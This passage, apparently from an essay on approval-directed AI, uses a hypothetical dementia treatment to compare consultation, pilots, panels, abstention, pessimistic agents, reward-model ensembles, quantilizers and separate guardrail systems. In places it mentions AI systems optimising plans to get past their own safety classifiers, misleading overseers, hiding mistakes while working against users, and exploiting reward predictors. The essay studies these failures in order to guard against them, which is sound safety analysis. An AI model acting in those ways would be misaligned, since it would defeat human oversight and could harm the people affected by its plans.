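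Such consultations also test whether Arthur's confidence is justified. If he asks only when he has doubts, nobody learns how often his confident forecasts are wrong. If 300 confident forecasts in a row prove right, his error rate is probably below 1%, since a predictor with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right.

### What the man can't answer

Even an AI that asks whenever it can will face questions the man can't usefully answer. Before it can offer him the memory treatment, it has to choose which compounds to test, which papers to trust and which side effects to look for, and make many smaller decisions. It weighs far more plans than anyone could discuss with it. It can consult him about the finished treatment, but by then it may have discarded a version he would have preferred, perhaps one that preserved less memory and left his feelings unchanged.

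Hugh also can't judge what he doesn't understand. If the AI asks whether to alter a receptor, he may say yes because the AI seems competent. Christiano worries on Arbital that an agent looking for whatever Hugh rates highly might find actions that he overrates because he doesn't understand them. Christiano suggests that Hugh should also approve of the steps in the agent's thinking. An agent that followed this rule wouldn't look for Hugh's mistakes, because he wouldn't approve of looking for them. But approving every step would take many more verdicts than anyone could give, so the agent would have to predict nearly all of them.

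Even when a patient understands a treatment plan, an AI that words its own questions can affect his answers, intentionally or not. One precaution is to have a different system, or a doctor with no stake in the treatment, describe the plan again. If the patient approves the plan after one description and rejects it after the other, his answer isn't yet reliable enough to act on.

Finally, he doesn't know what it is like to remember his wedding perfectly and not care about it. If the designers ask him at seventy, he can only predict his own reaction. To learn how people feel after living with the treatment, the designers need some people to take it.

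### Pilots

A pilot gives the treatment to a few volunteers and asks them about it afterwards. Once some people have lived with a plan, it is no longer novel, and a predictor can learn from their verdicts. A pilot is therefore a reply to step 2 as well as step 1.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100 per person, the treatment is worth giving to everybody if fewer than one person in eleven would regret it. A pilot of 33 people could test this, because if one in eleven did regret it, there would be only about a 4% chance that nobody in the pilot did. This holds only if volunteers resemble everyone else, and people who volunteer for a drug that stops memory loss probably want it more than most. People can also be asked individually, which is a good reason not to give it to everybody in the first place.

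The harder problem is that the drug helps produce the volunteers' verdicts, as it would for the man at eighty. If the effect wears off, the researchers can ask a volunteer after he has been off the drug for some months. He will remember what being on it was like and will be able to care about that again. They can also ask his wife, who never took it. If the effect doesn't wear off, they have only the verdicts of the treated volunteers, the people around them and those who refused, and asking more questions won't show which verdicts should count.

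Some effects appear only when many people take part. A pilot of 33 people can't show how families and funerals change when most old people have lost interest in the past. A pilot for a drug that slows a decline over twenty years may also take twenty years, and an AI competing with others may not wait that long.

### Panels

The regulator's decision affects people who will never take the drug, so a public verdict may be more appropriate than a patient's. A deliberative panel gives a group of citizens information and time to argue, then asks for their conclusions. Panels are expensive, but the decision rule shows when to hold one. Suppose the treatment would affect a million people, each with the same gain or loss as before, and a panel costs as much as 5,000 ordinary questions. If its verdict is reliable, a panel is worthwhile whenever the predicted chance of public approval is between 0.05%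 and 99.995%. For a small decision, such as choosing between two wordings of a leaflet, asking anyone at all probably isn't worthwhile.

AI systems may make panels cheaper. In a large British study from 2024, participants rated statements by the Habermas Machine, a language model system that drafts statements a group might agree on, above those by human mediators. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider whether such systems could ease the conflict between wide participation, serious discussion and political equality. They think much empirical, technical and theoretical work remains. Preferring a statement also doesn't show that people would still agree with it after living with the policy. And a statement that most of the panel likes may leave out the few members who would never give up their attachment to the past.

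*Agora* (2026), which uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus, reviews related work on Polis, an online consultation system. Language models could summarise very large amounts of public opinion for Polis, but they might also misrepresent people and give too much power to whoever interprets the results. An AI that summarised a consultation about its own plan would have that power over the plan's approval.

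The main limit on asking people is their attention. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine the opinions of thousands of people, but each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would allow far more consultation, but a representative speaking for the man at seventy would still have to predict what he thinks about the memory treatment.

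## Can a system hold back from plans whose approval it cannot forecast?

An AI that can neither ask the man nor predict his answer can still abstain, which means declining to act on a plan whose approval it can't forecast with confidence. Abstention answers step 1 because the AI no longer needs a good forecast for every plan, and step 2 because the AI doesn't carry out plans unlike any that people have judged. An AI that drops the memory treatment doesn't need to emulate anyone, but it does need to recognize when its forecasts are unreliable.

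### Fewer answers, fewer mistakes

The general method is selective prediction, in which a system gives each forecast a confidence score and acts only on forecasts whose score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but also lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers. C. K. Chow analyzed this tradeoff in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, which could reject a smudged letter instead of guessing.

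Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans and correctly forecasts human approval for 99% of the 500 clear ones, 90% of the 300 mixed ones and 60% of the 200 obscure ones.

| Plans the AI makes a forecast for | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 11.5% |
| Clear and mixed | 80% | 4.4% |
| Clear only | 50% | 1% |

The scores only need to rank the plans correctly, even if they aren't accurate probabilities. If the predictor wrongly ranks 20 obscure plans among the clear ones and misjudges 15 of them, the error rate in the bottom row rises from 1% to 3.8%. An AI that searches for plans with high predicted approval will tend to pick from those 20.

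Developers have often trained language models in ways that discourage abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always gives a better expected score. They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. For the memory treatment, the earlier payoffs of 10 and −100 give a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, and a penalty of 10 points.

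OpenAI's comparison of two of its 2025 models on short factual questions shows that abstaining can prevent many errors while losing few right answers. One model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong, about a third as many errors. It was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, which would be far too often for an irreversible treatment.

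Those questions all had known answers. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues also tested 20 language models on questions with no definite answer, such as those with a false premise or missing information. More powerful models were little better at holding back, and training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it. Developers have released much stronger models since, but a model can evidently get better at answering questions without getting much better at noticing when a question has no definite answer.

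A system might instead check whether a case resembles its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual ways of doing this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A program trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog because the aeroplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats. Similarly, an approval predictor trained on ordinary medicines could learn that people welcome drugs that work and have few physical side effects, and so be unusually confident that they would approve of the memory treatment.

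Yudkowsky (2015) made a similar point with ten barrels that a person can look inside but an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls, and the person is appalled. The mistake is obvious to the person but reasonable given the record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such predictions, gives the tenth barrel a 10/11 chance of holding red balls, the same as the threshold for the memory treatment. With the treatment, how much patients care about their past corresponds to the barrel's contents, and a trial that tested only their memory wouldn't record it.

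### Assuming the worst

A more cautious method gives each plan the lowest score that any plausible model gives it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent has many models of the world, weighted by how well they have predicted events so far. It selects models from the highest weight down until they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and follows the policy for which that reward is highest.

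Suppose three models of Hugh have weights of 70%, 24% and 6%, and predict that he would rate the memory treatment 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 respectively. All three predict 0.85 for an ordinary dementia drug. An agent that maximised the expected rating would choose the treatment, whose weighted average is 0.89. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent uses only the two most probable models, so the treatment's worst rating is 0.9 and the agent also chooses it. With β at 0.95, it has to include the third model, so the treatment's worst rating falls to 0.2 and the agent chooses the ordinary drug.

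Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers couldn't have described the event. For any such event, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, this model fits the observations as well as the true one does, so the agent always considers it if β, the agent's level of pessimism, is high enough. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, leaves the decision to a mentor, who may be a human.

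The chance that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the gloomy model's weight as a fraction of w. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.001, β has to be 0.999995 to lower this bound to 1%. An agent that favours simple models will give a smaller c to events that take longer to describe, so it would need a β closer to 1 to guard against old people losing interest in their past than against an explosion.

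The theorem applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, including the first cure for dementia. But the mentor can set a precedent. If a doctor acting as mentor gives the treatment to a few volunteers and the reward doesn't drop to zero, that refutes the model that predicted it would, and the agent can then consider the treatment. In practice, a pessimistic agent would wait for someone else to run a pilot.

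The agent can still do more than copy its mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it consults the mentor falls towards zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. However, the proofs assume that the true model is among the agent's candidates, and they don't limit how long the agent may take to reach the mentor's level. The computation is also intractable except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

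A rougher version subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each plan's score. A commenter on Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) suggested scoring a plan several standard deviations below its median estimate, and widening the margin as the AI searches more plans. In the earlier search with 1,000 strange plans among a million, subtracting three standard deviations of error lowers the best strange plan from about 10 to about 1, and the best familiar one only from 5.4 to 3.9. The AI then picks the familiar plan, which people would actually prefer, but this works only if the AI knows which plans are strange.

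### When every predictor makes the same mistake

Developers can estimate that uncertainty by training several predictors and seeing where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using Gao and colleagues' setup, in which a large "gold" model stands in for people. They either scored each answer by its lowest rating from any predictor or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. When they generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, these methods almost eliminated the fall in real quality and improved the result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the methods reduced the fall, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model removed the rest.

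The results in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) were less encouraging. Predictors that performed equally well on familiar data gave very different scores to the answers language models produced after training, so their disagreement was a useful warning. Ensembles of predictors did better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) than when they differed only in the final stage. But every member shared some errors, and language models trained against the ensemble still exploited them.

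Averaging predictors helps less when they share errors. In the earlier search where a predictor's errors varied as much as real approval, averaging ten predictors with independent errors would raise the winning plan's real approval from 3.4 to 4.6. If half of each predictor's error variance is common to all ten, averaging raises it only to 3.9, and adding more predictors of the same kind can't raise it above about 4.0.

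Predictors that learned from the same human writing will probably make the same mistakes about the memory treatment, so agreement among all ten may be only slightly better evidence than one prediction.

### Picking at random from the better plans

The designers can also limit how hard the AI searches. An AI told to win money on the stock market might cause a crash if its goal doesn't mention crashes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this example in announcing Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people already trust, such as the treatments experienced doctors might propose. It ranks those plans by predicted approval and picks at random from the best fraction q.

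With q at 0.001, no plan can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Expected harm can therefore be at most 1,000 times as high, even for kinds of harm nobody anticipated. If one in a million of the doctors' plans would be a disaster, the quantilizer's chance of choosing a disastrous plan is at most one in a thousand. It reaches that limit only if the predictor ranks every disaster among the best 0.1% of plans. The limit applies to each decision, so over 1,000 decisions the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63%.

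A quantilizer gives up some quality in return. With the predictor from the previous example, picking at random from the best 0.1% of plans gives an average real approval of about 2.4, compared with 3.4 for picking the top-scoring plan out of a million. But a quantilizer does much better when some plans are strange, even though it doesn't know which ones are. In the search with 1,000 strange plans, it picks a strange one about 13% of the time and gets an average real approval of about 2.7, compared with about 1 for an AI that always picks the top-scoring plan.

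The limit also applies to good plans that doctors would rarely propose. If they would propose the memory treatment once in a billion tries, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in a million, however highly the predictor rates it. Choosing from the best 0.1% is about as selective as making ten yes-or-no choices, which adds only modestly to what the doctors could do on their own. A designer who wants more superhuman plans has to lower q, which loosens the limit on risk in proportion.

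### Would a mistaken agent do harm?

Christiano argues that an approval-directed agent needs less protection than this because it fails gracefully. In his example on Arbital, the human overseer, Hugh, feels apathetic and rates actions only superficially. An agent with slightly wrong goals might hide the mistake and work against its users, but the approval-directed agent, Arthur, would just behave "lackadaisically". Somebody would soon notice, unless Hugh had approved of actions that concealed the problem. If Arthur were cleverer than expected, the only effect would be that he couldn't use all of his intelligence.

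Christiano developed this in an exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. He thought errors in predicting people would lead to regrettable actions rather than determined pursuit of alien goals. He expected that an AI following his predicted instructions would hardly ever predict one that would kill him, and he didn't think losing control of his machines was a much subtler outcome than dying. He suggested training a classifier to flag any instruction to which a person would have at least a 1% chance of objecting vigorously, and expected it to catch most of the instructions people really would object to.

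Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* gives more cases where a crude rule is enough. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of someone to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. If an AI is considering an action precisely because it would mislead its overseer, it shouldn't have trouble predicting that the overseer would object. This seems right to me, and it covers many of the worst plans. Christiano sets aside whether the predictor stays reliable on cases unlike its training data, though he thinks the most plausible way to address this is to train it on cases chosen to make it fail.

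The 1% classifier would also work well on the memory treatment. We can see that the man has at least a 1% chance of objecting strongly to caring less about his wedding, even if we don't know whether he would refuse the treatment. The AI would therefore hold back without resolving the question that makes the forecast hard.

Yudkowsky expected that a powerful search would find a proposal that Christiano would approve by mistake and that would kill him. Christiano had already accepted part of this, writing that something might go wrong if the AI optimised its plans to get past the classifier, though he thought such optimisation "should never ever happen". So the dispute depends on whether designers can build a capable AI that never optimises its plans against its own safeguards. If the AI takes each predicted instruction as it comes, Christiano's case is good, but an AI that compares a million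 plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval is already doing part of what he rules out.

Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagines an important objection that a person would raise at least once in every hundred rounds of instructions. In any one round, the most probable forecast is that the person won't raise it, so an AI that always acts on the most probable forecast will never predict the objection. An AI that drew its forecasts at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would have about a 63% chance of predicting it at least once in a hundred rounds.

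Even if Christiano is right that the failure wouldn't be malicious, people might not notice it in the case of the memory treatment. An AI that wrongly forecast approval and gave the drug to a million people would have no reason to resist correction. But the patients would be best placed to complain, and the drug would have made them care less about what they had lost.

### A separate system that can refuse

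In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose using a separate system to hold an AI back. This "Scientist AI" is not an agent and pursues no goals in the world. It forms theories that could explain the data and answers questions by weighing them, keeping track of its uncertainty. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

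The system judging the memory treatment would then at least have nothing to gain from approving it. But the guardrail would have to decide whether losing interest in one's past is a serious harm, and that depends partly on what people think of it. So it would still need to predict approval, though only well enough to recognise a substantial chance of disapproval. An AI that searched for plans the guardrail would pass could still find some that it wrongly passes. The paper sets out a research programme, so nobody yet knows how well such a guardrail would work on a superhuman AI's plans.

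### The price of caution

A system that abstains when it is unsure will mostly drop plans that are unlike any people have judged, and those plans are a large part of why people want a superhuman AI. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. People can approve the plan and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

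A system that holds back from plans whose approval it cannot forecast gives up less than it might seem, because a plan can have superhuman means and a familiar outcome. If the AI finds a strange molecule that lowers blood pressure safely, people can approve of the result without having an opinion on the molecule. The same would be true of a treatment that stopped memory loss and changed nothing else. The system gives up more by holding back when the outcome itself is new.

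Dropping a plan can also harm people. The World Health Organization estimates that nearly ten million people develop dementia every year, so if most of them would have wanted the treatment, a five-year delay would deny it to tens of millions of people who wanted it. The 91% threshold leaves out this harm because it assumes that doing nothing is worth 0. If leaving the man to lose his memory is worth −50, treating him is better whenever he has more than about a 45% chance of approving. Doing nothing also requires a forecast of approval, but that forecast is easy because many families have watched someone lose their memory and hated it.

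However, wrongly delaying a treatment is often a better mistake than wrongly approving it. A treatment that the AI drops this year is still available next year, when somebody may have tried it on volunteers, whereas people who have taken a drug with irreversible effects can't undo them. The AI can also report what it has found instead of silently discarding it, so people can decide whether to run a pilot.

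In the exchange on Arbital, Christiano says that an AI that has to get its instructions from people would be "operating at an incredible disadvantage" compared with one that predicts them. An AI that drops every doubtful plan would also be at a disadvantage, because its rivals may go ahead. If a competitor's AI sells the memory treatment anyway, the cautious AI protects nobody and loses the customers who might have funded a careful trial. Medicine partly avoids this problem because a regulator can hold every company to the same standard, but there may be no such regulator for AIs that choose business strategies or design weapons.

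Competition could also give developers a commercial reason to run the simulated people that abstention was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer losing business because its AI drops too many plans can lower the threshold, which makes mistakes more common, or give the AI better models of people so that it is uncertain less often. If step 4 is true, the best of those models would be emulations.
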